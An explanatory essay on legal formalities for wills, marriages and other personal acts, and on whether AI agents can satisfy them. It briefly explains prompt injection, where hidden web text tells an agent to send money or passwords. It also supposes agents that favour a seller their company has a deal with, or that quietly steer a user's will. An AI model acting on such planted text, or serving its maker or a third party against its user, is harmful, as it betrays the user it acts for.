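# Legal Formalities That Require a Person's Presence, and What They Imply for AI Agents

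## Why the law asks for signatures, witnesses and personal appearance

A legal formality is a step the law requires for an act to be valid or provable, whatever the person intended. Examples include putting a contract in writing, swearing an oath before an official, and signing a will in front of two witnesses. Most daily business requires no formalities, and people can now leave much of it to software. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions with little step-by-step human direction, can order goods in its user's name, and the order will ordinarily bind the user. The agent can also draft the user's will, but it cannot make the will legally valid. In most American states, a valid will requires a document, the signature of the testator (the person whose will it is) and two witnesses, so a user who only told the agent to take care of it would die without a will.

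The difference comes from the steps the law attaches to each act, not from the amount of money involved. An agent with access to a brokerage account could spend more in an afternoon than the will would ever pass on. When people talk about these legal steps, they often treat three different demands as one.

### Form, presence and personal performance

The least demanding requirements concern form, such as writing or a signature, and a person can meet them alone and anywhere. A presence requirement is stricter because the person must appear, physically or by live video, before someone else, such as a witness, notary or judge. A personal act is one that the law does not let anyone perform or decide on another's behalf.

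The law can impose one of these demands without the others. A seller of land can often send a friend with a power of attorney to the notary, so somebody must appear, but it need not be the seller. A postal vote must be the voter's own choice, although no official watches the voter make it. Wills usually combine all three demands. The decision must be the testator's own, but statutes typically allow another person to write the testator's name, as Glover (2014) points out in *Decoupling the Law of Will-Execution*.

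Each requirement affects an AI agent differently. Form hardly hinders it, because software can produce a document and, where the law accepts electronic signatures, apply one. A presence requirement calls for a person to appear in a room or live on a screen, and an agent can at best fake that. The rule on personal acts excludes every substitute, human or artificial, so the user's lawyer cannot make a will on the user's behalf either. Some rules that seem aimed at machines were therefore made much earlier to stop people acting through representatives.

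### What formalities are for

American lawyers still discuss the reasons for these formalities in terms that come from two 1941 articles, neither of which cites the other. Lon Fuller's *Consideration and Form* covers contracts, and Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson's *Classification of Gratuitous Transfers* covers wills and gifts.

Fuller wrote about consideration, the common-law rule that a promise binds only if the other side gives something in return. He treated the rule partly as a formality and asked what purposes formalities serve. One is to provide evidence. When two people later disagree about a promise, a court wants better evidence than their memories, and Fuller thought a written document, a witness or a notary's certificate could each supply it. He thought even the Roman *stipulatio*, a spoken exchange ceremonious enough for bystanders to remember, could do so to some extent.

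The cautionary function does its work earlier, on the person who is about to act. Having to stop and sign, or to melt wax and press a seal into it, checks a rash promise before it becomes binding. (CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of a free online contracts casebook, lists a separate "deterrent" function in Fuller, but Glover treats that as another name for the cautionary one.)

Fuller's most original idea was the channelling function of legal forms, which he compared to language. A speaker has to put vague thoughts into words that others know, and a person with an economic or family aim has to put it into a lease, a sealed contract or a conveyance so that others can recognise it. Formality, he wrote, "furnishes a simple and external test of enforceability". But he did not think form should always prevail. Duncan Kennedy, in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*,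 reads Fuller's article as a step towards the modern habit of weighing competing considerations, with people's freedom to arrange their own affairs as first among equals. On that reading, a formality is justified only if its benefits outweigh the harm of frustrating people's intentions.

By the time anyone disputes a will, the testator (the person who made it) is usually dead, and this problem shaped what Gulliver and Tilson wrote. Oral accounts of what the testator wanted are unreliable because memories fade and the people giving the accounts may have a stake in the outcome. A signed and witnessed paper preserves the wording, provides a handwriting sample and may help the court find someone who was present. Gulliver and Tilson called this the evidentiary function. Their ritual function corresponds to Fuller's cautionary function, since the ceremony rules out the possibility that the testator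 was only thinking aloud or trying out a draft. They also described a protective function, which Fuller's list lacks. Witnesses with nothing to gain make it harder for a relative to bully, deceive or impersonate the testator during the signing.

They gave little weight to the last purpose, protecting the testator. They argued that deathbed wills had become rarer and that people with property to leave are not a helpless class. Courts also have direct remedies for fraud and undue influence. John Langbein's *Substantial Compliance with the Wills Act* (1975), which combined the two lists, was harsher and called the witness rules "pitifully inadequate to protect the testator from determined crooks". That objection is fair for determined crooks but weaker for an impatient relative, since having to find two outsiders may put him off.

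Langbein's synthesis gives formalities four functions: evidentiary, channelling, cautionary and protective. His own addition was to apply Fuller's channelling function to wills, where a standard form lets a court process an estate without having to work out whether a paper was meant as a will. The Uniform Electronic Wills Act, a model law for American states, is meant to preserve all four functions without paper, according to its commentary, which the New York lawyer Hani Sarji reproduces. There, the cautionary function covers both serious intent and the finality of the text, and the protective function covers the testator's mental capacity as well as coercion and forgery. One can likewise ask how to preserve the four functions when the person is absent.

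A formality can also survive long after it has stopped serving its purpose. The seal is the standard example. In a 1982 passage reprinted by CALI, the contracts scholar Melvin Eisenberg describes how hot wax and a physical object that stood for its owner gave way to a printed word or the initials "L.S.", which few signers notice and fewer understand. By then, about two-thirds of the states had changed the rule that a seal makes a promise enforceable. The decline had already defeated a claim in 1930. A married man had promised a former lover $1,000 a month, among other things, in a written agreement under seal, and she claimed $375,700 when he went bankrupt. The judge rejected the claim because she had given nothing in exchange, and remarked that the seal would have decided the case in her favor a hundred years earlier.

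Langbein suspected that the same was happening to the signature, since people now sign for so many minor things. C. Douglas Miller, another wills scholar whom Glover cites, answered that routine signing may strengthen the signature's effect, because everyone has learned that an unsigned paper is not final. Miller's answer seems right about finality, but it doesn't seem to address reflection, since a person can know that a signature settles the matter and still sign without reading.

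### Identity and friction

Two further effects matter for software but get little separate attention in the classic four. One is proof of identity. The older writers treated it as part of evidence, on the assumption that the handwriting would show who had signed. But a complete record of what happened may not show who was there. An agent's log, for example, may list every page it opened and every button it pressed, to the second, without showing whether its user was present. Evidence is also used in a later dispute, whereas a notary who compares a face with a passport can stop the act before it takes effect. Even so, an identity check establishes rather little by itself, because a correctly identified person may be confused, or frightened of someone waiting outside.

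The other effect is friction, meaning the time, expense and effort that a formality adds, which limit how often and how fast people do something. Friction resembles caution but works even when nobody stops to think. If each appearance takes twenty minutes, one person can make at most twenty-four in an eight-hour day. In 1941 people had little reason to count this limit as a benefit, since the expense of a trip to a lawyer's office kept some people from making wills at all. Now that software can repeat an act thousands of times, the same friction limits the volume of such acts, and a legislator who abolishes a tiresome step may unintentionally remove that limit.

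### Having a formality and enforcing it strictly

None of this yet explains why the law should void an act over a missed step. Vasil and Hellen Pavlinko, an immigrant couple who spoke little English, had a lawyer prepare matching wills and signed them in front of the lawyer and an assistant. By mistake, each signed the other's. In 1959, after both had died, a Pennsylvania court refused to accept Vasil's will, although everyone agreed about what had happened and what the couple had wanted. There had been a writing, a ceremony and witnesses, but not exact compliance with the formalities.

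Glover separates the effects of following the formalities from the effects of strictly enforcing them. A testator who follows the steps leaves evidence, gains some protection, pauses to think and sends the court a clear signal. Strict enforcement affects testators as a whole. The threat of invalidity pushes people to prepare, hire lawyers and act while they are still healthy, which Glover calls the clarifying function. It also makes forgery less worthwhile. Courts can quickly tell valid documents from invalid ones, but only if nearly everyone has to use the same form, so Glover moves the channelling function to strict enforcement. Finally, strict enforcement impedes will-making, since hurried attempts fail and the estate passes to the family under the default rules.

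The law professor Eric Posner pointed out that the usefulness of a written contract explains why people would choose one, but not why the law should require one, especially where the burden of the paperwork outweighs the protection.

For wills, Glover finds the benefits of strictness too small to justify results like the Pavlinkos'. He would let courts uphold a defective will when there is clear and convincing evidence of intent, a rule that ten states had adopted by 2014. He argues that careful people would still follow the formalities to spare their heirs a lawsuit. Langbein's review of foreign jurisdictions with relaxed rules found no increase in careless will-making. *Wills Formalities in the Twenty-First Century* (2019) describes states that have also relaxed other rules, accepting handwritten wills or witnesses who stand to inherit where older law would have refused them.

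This evidence comes from a time when people produced defective documents one at a time, and a court can look into the intentions behind a few odd papers a year. If software makes plausible papers very easy to produce, it becomes more valuable to be able to reject non-conforming ones without an inquiry, and to have forgers risk a loss if they get a step wrong. The case for leniency towards the Pavlinkos does not automatically apply to a registry facing ten thousand filings by agents.

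### How a person delegates to an AI agent

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and act independently, operates without step-by-step human control, and pursues a goal with minimal intervention. A user states the goal in ordinary language and gives the agent access to accounts and tools, perhaps with a spending limit. The agent reads the information available to it, acts, checks the result and chooses its next action. The user is the principal, the person or company for whom an agent acts. A mandate is a recorded grant of authority that states what the agent may do and within what limits.

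No mandate covers every situation. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees, which the user had presumably not thought to rule out. Instructions to human agents have the same gaps, and the law fills them with implied authority, which allows an agent to do what he or she reasonably understands the task to need. How well software judges what is reasonable is a technical question, and the answer keeps changing.

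Prompt injection is a different kind of danger, in which an attacker hides text in a web page, email or document, for example in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to send money or passwords somewhere. The user's instructions and the material the agent reads both reach the underlying model as text, so the model may follow the planted text as if it were the user's instruction. The agent then acts for the attacker while using the user's genuine logins. Traditional safeguards against pressure and trickery assume that the person at risk is the one signing, but here the attack targets the agent, and the user may be calm, competent and in another city. The evidence also becomes less reliable, because the record of the act can look exactly like that of an authorised one.

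### Why the law treats the agent as a tool

The leading American restatement of agency law, which Riedl and Desai use for their definition, describes agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Software cannot agree to this. It also cannot bear the consequences that discourage human agents from exceeding their authority. Someone who is authorized to spend $100 on a delivery and spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50, but nobody can collect that money from a program.

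A human agent also owes a legal duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that finds an item for sale at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The software has no such duty, so the user has to look for a claim against the company, and may never learn that the cheaper offer existed.

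No legal system has made an AI system a legal person, according to Blycha and colleagues. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands recognise certain organisations that run partly on code, but that recognition applies to the organisation, not the code. Under the rule of attribution, the law treats an agent's or a machine's act as the act of the principal. When Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, the tribunal called the submission "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

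Blycha and colleagues think attribution works too slowly for machines. They argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority it used. They predict broad economic instability without something like the registry they have designed, a forecast that is somewhat less credible because they are promoting that registry. But their distinction between access and authority is sound, because a court may need proof of authority that a valid login doesn't provide.

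Attribution also explains the contrast between the groceries and the will. It determines whose act something is, while a formality governs how the act must be done, so attributing an agent's work to the testator does not satisfy a requirement for two witnesses. A legislature could change that by accepting an agent's log in place of the witnesses or a general mandate in place of the signature. Whether it should depends on the purposes the witnesses and the signature serve, and the same is true for a court filing or a card payment. Who must be identified: the person who signs, the one who decides, or the one who will pay? What must someone be able to prove afterwards? Who has to deliberate, and would it be enough to do so once, when granting the mandate? Who needs protection, and from whom, now that an attacker can target the agent instead of the person? Is the aim to slow down each act or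 to limit how many there are?

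## A will signed before two witnesses

Wills are a good test case for those questions because English law has required almost the same steps for making one since 1837. Section 9 of the *Wills Act 1837*, which applies in England and Wales, is a few lines long. A person can follow it with just a document, something to sign with and two other people, without a lawyer or an official.

### What section 9 requires

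The will must be in writing. The written text provides most of the evidence of what the testator intended, because it fixes the wording before anyone has a reason to dispute it. Section 9 does not limit who composes the text. A testator can write it, copy it from a book, or have a solicitor or chatbot draft it.

Either the testator or "some other person in his presence and by his direction" must then sign the will. It must also appear that the testator meant the signature to give the will effect. This serves the cautionary function by marking the point at which the testator commits to the draft. It also helps with channelling, since the official who checks wills after a death can see at once that the document is meant to be final.

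The testator must sign, or acknowledge an earlier signature, in front of at least two witnesses who are present at the same time. Each witness then signs in the testator's presence, though the other witness may have left by then. A court can later question both witnesses, and a relative who wants to dictate the will has to get the testator to sign or acknowledge it in front of two other people. The Act also cancels any gift to a witness or a witness's spouse, so witnesses normally gain nothing by lying.

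Courts have applied the timing requirement strictly. Solicitors Journal's *Law reform body proposes giving courts 'dispensing powers' in will disputes* describes *Re Groffman*, in which the judge was "perfectly satisfied" that the document contained the dead man's wishes but had to reject it because the two witnesses had acted separately. In *Re Colling*, the will failed because a nurse who was witnessing the signature went to help someone else before the patient had finished signing.

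Witnesses must also "attest", but the Act prescribes no form of words for this, and it is unclear whether it means anything beyond being present and signing. *Testing Times for Attestation* discusses the question. Most professionally drafted wills include a short clause above the witnesses' names stating that everyone signed in the right order. If a will looks regular, courts tend to presume that the required steps took place, so in most estates nobody asks the witnesses what they saw.

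### Why the law is stricter with wills

The summary of *Modernising Wills Law*, published in May 2025 by the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, gives several reasons for treating wills as unique. A will has no second party who would read it critically before agreeing to it. People regularly make wills without professional help. Above all, nobody can prove a will until the testator is dead, which may be decades after the signing, so the testator is never available to explain it.

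A lender who notices a missing signature can send the contract back, but a defect in a will usually comes to light after the testator has died, when nobody can correct it. Good evidence is therefore more valuable for a will than for other transactions, and the penalty for a mistake is harsher. That penalty falls on the intended heirs, who lose the inheritance, rather than on the careless testator, who never learns of the mistake.

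A testator may revoke a will at any time before death. A court therefore has to know that the testator meant the paper seriously when signing it, and that no later document replaced it.

### The hand, the words and the choice

The physical act of signing is the easiest part of making a will to delegate. A testator who cannot hold a pen can tell someone else to sign, and the will is equally valid as long as the testator is present when they do. In *Barrett v Bem* (2012), a dying man in hospital could not steady his hand, so his sister, who stood to inherit everything, signed for him. The Court of Appeal refused to accept the will because he had let her sign without telling her to, which he could have done with words or a gesture.

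The rule against gifts to witnesses does not cover someone who signs the will on the testator's behalf. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Will-Making Formalities* notes that even a sole beneficiary could sign for the testator. The Law Commission wants to cancel gifts to these signers and to the unmarried partners of signers and witnesses.

Testators can also let someone else word the will, but they must know and approve its contents. This means understanding that they are making a will, what it says and its broad effect. Volume II of the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), a draft Bill to replace the 1837 Act, would put this judge-made requirement into statute unchanged. The draft also keeps an exception from *Parker v Felgate* (1883) for a testator who gives instructions with a clear mind and then declines mentally. The will can still be valid if it carries out those instructions,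 they still reflect what the testator wants, and the testator at least understands at the signing that this is the will they asked for.

The choice of who inherits is harder to delegate. Someone with a power of attorney cannot make a will for the person who granted it. If a person has lost the mental capacity to make a will, a specialist court, the Court of Protection, can order one for them, known as a statutory will. So only a judge can make this choice for someone else, and only when that person can no longer make it.

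A testator can leave some of the choices in a will to others, such as by letting executors pick among charities. But in 1944 the House of Lords struck down Caleb Diplock's gift of the rest of his estate to whatever "charitable or benevolent" objects his executors might select, because "benevolent" covered purposes that were not charitable in law, and a testator must choose those personally. A will can also let trustees choose among private individuals. In *Re Beatty* (1990) the High Court upheld a will that let trustees share out a large sum among such people as they thought fit, and the judge doubted that there was any general rule against delegating testamentary choice. The testator must still personally make the will that gives this discretion, naming who holds it and what it covers.

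### Three jobs for an AI

An AI that drafts the text is in the same legal position as a solicitor or a book of forms. The risk is that the testator may not understand what it has written. *Elderly client "did not understand" change solicitor made to will* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge criticised a solicitor for failing to make sure that an elderly client with Parkinson's disease understood a change to his own instructions. A chatbot can also change a user's instructions to improve them without saying so, and a user who skims four fluent pages may not notice. But the conversation leaves a word-for-word record of the instructions, which many solicitors' files do not. Such a record could save a will under the *Parker v Felgate* exception, if the court can establish who typed the instructions.

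According to the Law Commission's impact assessment, *Wills Law Reform* (2025), a court can now correct a will that contains a clerical error or that rests on a misunderstanding of the testator's instructions. It cannot correct words that the drafter chose on purpose while mistaken about their effect. The remedy therefore depends on the drafter's state of mind, and it would be hard for a probate judge to establish whether a language model chose a phrase on purpose. The Commission would let courts correct this kind of mistake too, which would make the question unnecessary. Until then, disappointed heirs can sue a solicitor who мade the mistake, and who carries insurance, but they may have nobody worth suing if the testator used a general-purpose chatbot.

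Whether an AI agent can operate the signing software is a closer question. Section 9 refers to "some other person", and the Commission's draft Bill to "another individual", a word lawyers use only for human beings. An AI agent is neither, so it cannot sign as the testator's substitute. The better argument is that the testator signed the will herself, using the software as she would a pen. That argument looks strong if she tells the agent to sign now, while two witnesses watch the screen, at least where the law accepts electronic wills. It looks hopeless if the agent applies her signature one night because she asked it a month earlier to get her affairs in order. Even a human helper could not sign for her in that case, since she was not present and did not direct that signature.

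Whether an AI may decide the gifts in a will depends on when it decides. A user can ask it for a proposed division of the estate, read the proposal, agree to it and sign before witnesses. That will is valid even if every idea in it came from the AI, because the legal test is whether the testator understood and intended the terms, regardless of who thought of them. But a will cannot leave everything "to whomever my assistant selects after my death". Trustees can hold such a discretion because they are legal persons who owe duties and whom a court can remove, and software is not a legal person. A testator might instead appoint a human trustee and ask the trustee to consult the software, but the decision would then legally be the trustee's own.

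Altering a will requires a signature and two witnesses, just as making it did, so an agent can't easily keep the will up to date by moving a legacy whenever the user falls out with a cousin. This inconvenience has some value because it limits revisions to those for which the testator will trouble two other people.

### Witnesses on a screen

The first large change to the presence requirement came during the pandemic, when a temporary order extended "presence" in section 9 to video links for wills made from 31 January 2020. A second order extended the rule to the end of January 2024. Electronic signatures were still not allowed, so the testator signed on paper during a live call, the paper was sent to the witnesses, and they signed it on another call while the testator watched. If the testator died while the document was in the post, there was no valid will.

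In the United States, Nevada has allowed electronic wills since 2001, and other states have followed with their own statutes or by adopting the Uniform Electronic Wills Act of 2019. Under the uniform act, the will must be readable as text when the testator signs it, which rules out a video message. It needs two witnesses, and each state that adopts the act decides whether they may attend by video. But anyone who signs on the testator's behalf must be physically present. It seems right to be stricter about proxies, because a witness only has to observe, while a remote proxy would be signing the testator's name, and to the testator this would look much like software doing it.

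The Law Commission, by contrast, would let both the witnesses and the proxy signer of an electronic will take part by visual transmission. Its draft allows this only for electronic wills, so paper wills would again have to be signed with everybody in the room.

Electronic wills would also have to use a "reliable system", which paper wills do not need. The system would have to link each signature to the signatory at the time of signing, identify the will so that it cannot be confused with a copy, and protect it from alteration or destruction by anyone except the testator or a person the testator has authorised. In *Electronic Wills after Modernising Wills Law*, Patterson (2026) counts three separate technologies in what the draft presents as a single formality: establishing identity, storing the file safely and preventing tampering. As Patterson reads it, the Commission's analysis excludes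 typed names and pasted images of signatures, and a file on a home computer or in a personal cloud account would not qualify either. Patterson concludes that the infrastructure the Commission has specified does not yet exist.

AI agents make that strictness easier to defend. An agent with its user's passwords can open, edit and delete whatever the user can, and the storage service will record each change under the user's name. Deleting the file would not revoke the will, because destroying a will revokes it only if the testator intends that result. But the heirs would have to prove what the missing document contained. A system that relies on an ordinary login would not prevent this. To satisfy the condition in substance, it would need a check that the agent cannot pass on the user's behalf.

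None of this is law in England yet. The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, sent an initial reply in May 2025, calling the current law outdated and promising announcements "in due course". Under its agreement with the Commission, the government should have responded in full within a year, by May 2026, but it still had not done so in June 2026. *Peers pressure government over electronic wills inaction* (Rose, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee complained about the delay at the start of November, and that its chair remarked that people can use electronic signatures to build up an estate but not to leave it to anyone. *Minister drops major hint on allowing electronic wills* (Rose, 2026), published on 25 November, reports Sackman's answer that officials were working on the recommendations and that electronic wills "could modernise the will-making process". She promised the full response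 "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

### Excusing defects

The Commission also proposes that a court could treat a document as a valid will even if the testator missed one or more of the formalities. Americans call this the harmless error rule, and Commonwealth lawyers call it a dispensing power. South Australia introduced one in 1975. Unlike the version Glover favours, the Law Commission's draft does not require clear and convincing evidence. The court need only be satisfied that the document showed what the person wanted when they made it and continued to do so until they died.

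A court could consider any record the person made, including electronic files and sound or video recordings, though not a purely oral statement. In 2017 a judge in Queensland, Australia, used such a power to accept even an unsent text message as a will. The message, on the phone of a man who had killed himself, left his house and pension savings to his brother and nephew and ended with the words "my will". His widow argued that an unsent message was only a draft. The judge thought the man had more likely left it unsent so that nobody would find out in time to stop him.

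In that case the court had to work out from one message a decision that a signature would have settled. People who talk to an AI assistant every day will leave far more material of this kind. Suppose a user complains about a daughter in March, in April asks for a will that leaves her out, and never signs it. A son who would have gained from the draft could take it to court. The second condition, that the wish lasted until death, should defeat most such claims, but it would not stop people from bringing them, and the assistant's polished draft would make the user's intention look more final than it was.

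The Law Commission understands that letting courts excuse defects in wills has caused no "disproportionate increase" in litigation in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That leaves room for some increase, and the Commission's summary gives no figures. The Commission's impact assessment lists more litigation over formal validity among the continuing costs of reform. Some rise seems close to inevitable, because at present nobody bothers to sue over a plainly invalid will, and a power to excuse defects gives people a reason to. Langbein found that relaxed rules did not make people careless when making wills, but that finding doesn't cover how often their families go to court.

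The benefit is just as hard to measure. The impact assessment estimates that more than 370,000 people a year die leaving a will in England and Wales, but there is no data on how many of those wills fail for obvious defects. Some of the people the Commission consulted thought such failures were rare, and others thought they were fairly common. They agreed more that the people who suffer are those who make their wills at home. For them the case for a dispensing power is good even if lawsuits increase somewhat, since without one more wills will fail as the one in *Groffman* did. That case is less certain to hold once machines can produce the documents, and a stricter standard of proof than the English draft contains would add protection with little downside.

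### How much the witnesses protect

A witness to an English will confirms only that the testator signed it, or acknowledged a signature, in front of them. The witness does not have to read the document, ask for identification or judge whether the testator is of sound mind. Under the Law Commission's draft, the witness would not even need to know that the paper was a will. The Commission nevertheless concluded that the duty to attest "should not be removed", as Nelsons' *The Law Commissioner's Update To The Wills Act 1837* reports, and it left the other core formalities in place.

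The two-witness rule is some obstacle to a stranger with a forged will, who would need two accomplices or two more forged signatures. But the Law Commission describes fraud and forgery as "not unusual" in cases about wills and says the culprit is most often a relative, friend or carer, who can bring the witnesses along. Undue influence, which means pressure that overpowers a person's will without persuading them, usually happens in private, well before the signing. A frightened testator may seem calm and ready to sign by the time the witnesses arrive. Video makes pressure and fraud even harder to notice, because the camera does not show who is standing behind it and the face on the call may be a deepfake.

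The Commission seems to accept that witnesses cannot guard against undue influence, since its main remedy does not involve them. At present, the person who alleges undue influence must prove it, generally from circumstantial evidence and after the victim has died. Under the draft, once there are reasonable grounds to suspect undue influence, the court may find that it happened unless the other side proves otherwise. The burden would then usually fall on the person who knows most about how the will was made.

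This remedy only partly fits an AI adviser. The draft deals with influence that "a person" exerts, so it would cover a relative who secretly instructs the testator's assistant to disparage a sibling, and the stored conversations might be better evidence of the pressure than anyone's memory. It is less clear whether the draft covers an assistant that steers its user towards a particular charity without being told to. The assistant has probably convinced the user, and the law allows persuasion. The user understands the will, which meets the requirement of knowledge and approval, and willingly signs it in front of two witnesses, as section 9 requires.

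## Marriage, voting and other decisions nobody may make for another

The Court of Protection can make a will for someone who has lost the capacity to make one, but it cannot consent to a marriage for that person. Marriage is the standard example of a personal act, but some legal systems allow a stranger to speak the vows on someone else's behalf. This is possible because deciding to marry and declaring that decision are separate steps, and lawmakers have been much more willing to let someone else do the declaring.

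### Vows in person, by proxy and by video

Under section 1311 of the German Civil Code, in the English version in *Book 4. Family Law*, a couple must make their marriage declarations "in person and both must be present at the same time". They must do so before a registrar, and neither may attach a condition. A bride can't, for example, agree to marry on condition that her husband finds a job. The ban on conditions serves the channelling function, because after the ceremony anyone can tell whether the two are married without investigating whether a condition was met.

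Montana's rules are far looser. Under the Montana Legislature's *Solemnization and registration* (2011), a party who cannot attend the wedding may authorise "a third person to act as proxy" in writing. The officiant must be satisfied that the absent party is unable to attend and has consented; otherwise, the couple can ask the district court for permission. One of the two must live in Montana or be on active duty in the US armed forces. The law does not limit proxies to one party, so some couples marry with both absent and a proxy for each. According to Flathead Beacon's *Double Proxy Weddings Boom in the Flathead* (2012), Montana was then the only state to allow double-proxy marriage, while Texas, Colorado and California allowed a proxy for one party.

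Montana's double-proxy marriage law dates from statehood in 1889. Peg Allison, the clerk of court in Flathead County, thinks it was partly meant for people who lived far from a county seat. A new use emerged in 2003, when the father of a soldier in Iraq asked a local lawyer whether his son could marry an Italian girlfriend by double proxy. In KTVH's *Double-proxy marriages are on the rise in Montana*, Allison gives figures of about 1,200 such weddings in 2019, 4,200 in 2020 and 4,300 in 2021. She attributes the increase to the pandemic, and commercial agencies now sell the service too. Use of this old exception more than tripled between 2019 and 2020, but the figures don't measure how many of these couples would otherwise have married in person.

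Utah requires couples to speak for themselves when they marry, but adults can do so from anywhere. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* (2024) requires each party to declare, willingly and without duress, an intention to marry. Two adults must witness the declaration, and the officiant must be physically in Utah. Nobody may use a power of attorney to obtain the licence. Everyone except the officiant can join by video, but Utah County's *Applying For A License* explains that all of them must be able to see and hear one another in real time. Applicants use a phone to scan a government ID and their own face, as the Daily Herald's *Bill adding guardrails to virtual wedding ceremonies passes through Senate committee* reports. If either party is a minor, the applicants and the consenting parent must go to the clerk's office in person, which keeps physical presence for the people most likely to need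 its protective function.

ITIF's *The Digital Marriage Divide* (2026) found only one state besides Utah, New York, with a fully online licence process in at least one of the major jurisdictions it examined. Todd Weiler, a Utah state senator and lawyer, told a committee in 2024 that a client had hired him to undo a plural marriage that Utah County had performed by video for people in the Middle East. According to KSL's *Utah could become 'the Las Vegas of virtual weddings,' state senator says*, he said he was happy for the state to become the Las Vegas of virtual weddings, but not of child or plural ones. An early draft of his bill required one party to be in Utah, but after talks with the counties he settled for identity checks and penalties.

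The Utah Legislature returned to the idea in 2026 with a draft that would have voided remote marriages between non-residents who were not together in the state. Its *Fiscal Note, S.B. 257* (2026) estimated that one such proposal would cost Utah County about $1.9 million a year in fees from some 15,800 non-residents. Its *Marriage Amendments* (2026), which did pass, changed only the section on improperly solemnised marriages. In July 2026 the county still offered remote ceremonies to couples anywhere in the world.

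### What courts abroad made of them

Utah County, which marries couples by video, warns applicants in six languages that their marriage may be invalid in the country where they live. Israel has no civil marriage but has long recognised civil marriages that its citizens contract abroad, and in 2023 its Supreme Court extended this recognition to Utah's video weddings. About 1,200 Israeli couples had used the service by March of that year.

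German courts took the opposite view. Two Nigerians living in Germany married in May 2021 on a video call with an official in Utah and received an American certificate. When the local authorities would not accept it, they applied to marry at a German registry office, mainly to get a ruling on whether they were already married. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, held in *Beschluss XII ZB 244/22* (2024) that they were not. A man and a woman who marry in Germany must normally use the German form. The court reasoned that consent is the essential part of a marriage, so the wedding takes place wherever the couple express their consent, even if the official is abroad. German rules apply if even one of them declares consent from Germany, and this couple had not appeared before a German registrar. A Berlin administrative court (VG Berlin) reached the same result in *21 K 362/24*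 (2025) for a man who had married a Bulgarian woman through Utah.

Three years before the Utah ruling, the same federal court had accepted a marriage whose ceremony neither spouse attended, even by video. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss XII ZB 309/21* (2021), a German woman and a Syrian man had signed powers of attorney before a notary in Germany and sent them to the Mexican state of Baja California Sur, where two local people they had never met went through the ceremony for them. The law there allows this, and the wedding counted as taking place in Mexico because the proxies spoke there.

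So the couple who said yes themselves on a video call are unmarried, even though the couple who sent two strangers to say it for them are married. The court conceded that the formality might serve much the same purposes in both situations, but the statute requires the German form for weddings in Germany, and only the legislature can change that. It added that a foreign official has no reason to look for German obstacles to a marriage, such as signs that it is a sham, but this is equally true of an official in Mexico. The 2024 ruling is therefore little guide to how well a video call proves consent. The Utah official had at least seen and heard the couple. The court also pointed out that same-sex marriages follow the formal rules of the country that keeps the register, so Utah's rules would have applied to a same-sex couple on an identical call.

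Judges are still working out how close a person has to be to count as present. German law lets two foreigners marry in Germany before an authorised official of their own country, and in 2025 a Somali couple went to their embassy to do so. The bride was afraid to go in because her asylum claim was still open. The consular officer spoke to both of them on the pavement, and the groom then went inside while the bride followed the ceremony through an open window and a video call. In *Nachbeurkundung einer nach Heimatrecht vor ausländischem Konsularbeamten in Deutschland geschlossenen Ehe* (2026), the appeal court, OLG Bamberg, ordered the registry office to record the marriage. The court relied on her being just outside and on the officer's conversation with her, and did not treat the video link as decisive. A further appeal is listed at the federal court.

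### Carrying a yes and choosing a spouse

The Mexican wedding counted as valid because the Bundesgerichtshof distinguishes between two kinds of proxy. The first kind only makes the declaration, much as a messenger would, for an absent person who has already decided to marry and chosen the spouse. The court treats this as a matter of form, so the law of the place where the ceremony happens can allow it. The second kind may decide whether the marriage goes ahead or who the spouse will be, and so supplies part of the will to marry. That is a matter of substance, which each person's home law governs, and German law forbids Germans to marry this way wherever the ceremony is held.

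In the Mexican case, each power of attorney named the other spouse and permitted no other match, so the proxies had nothing to choose. But the couple had no contact details for their proxies and couldn't have called them off if they had changed their minds. The lower court answered that neither spouse claimed to have changed their mind, and the federal court let that answer stand. This was enough for a couple who wanted to be married, but it wouldn't help someone who changed their mind after signing and couldn't reach their proxy, whereas a person who appears before a registrar can still refuse at the last moment.

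Software could do better on this point than two strangers in Mexico, because a user can cancel an instruction until the moment it takes effect. But existing law leaves little room for software in this role. Montana's statute refers to a third person, which software is not, and a German registry office will not accept even a human proxy. If a legislature opened the role to AI agents, an agent instructed to confirm at noon on Friday that its user will marry Anna Schmidt would be a messenger, and a recorded message would do as well. An agent instructed to find a suitable spouse and marry her on the user's behalf would be deciding whom the user marries.

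The harder case is an agent that must go through with the wedding unless it learns something troubling about Anna. It would usually say yes, but the marriage would depend on what the agent counted as troubling, so it would hold some of the power that the German court reserves for the couple. As a workable test, an agent is doing more than carrying a message if it could have produced a different result while staying within its instructions.

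By that test AI agents are seldom messengers, since people use them to avoid spelling everything out. The shopping bot that bought the expensive eggs carried out its user's wish to have eggs, but it chose the price. This mixture doesn't affect the validity of a grocery purchase, because the law lets people delegate both carrying out a decision and making one. For a personal act, a court would have to separate what the user decided from what the agent decided. It could do that only with a record of the user's exact instruction, not with a log entry such as "marriage confirmed, 12:00".

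### Decisions closed to every substitute

Marriage also appears on a short list of decisions in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which governs decisions in England and Wales for people who cannot make them themselves. Under section 27 nothing in the Act permits anyone to consent on another person's behalf to:

- marriage or a civil partnership
- sexual relations
- a divorce, or the end of a civil partnership, on the basis of two years' separation (a ground that English law has since abolished)
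- the placing of a child for adoption, or an adoption order
- fertility treatment and related matters under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Acts

The section also covers parental responsibility, except in matters of a child's property. With some exceptions, section 28 excludes treatment for mental disorder when the Mental Health Act's compulsory treatment rules apply to the patient. Section 29 excludes voting in referendums and elections for public office.

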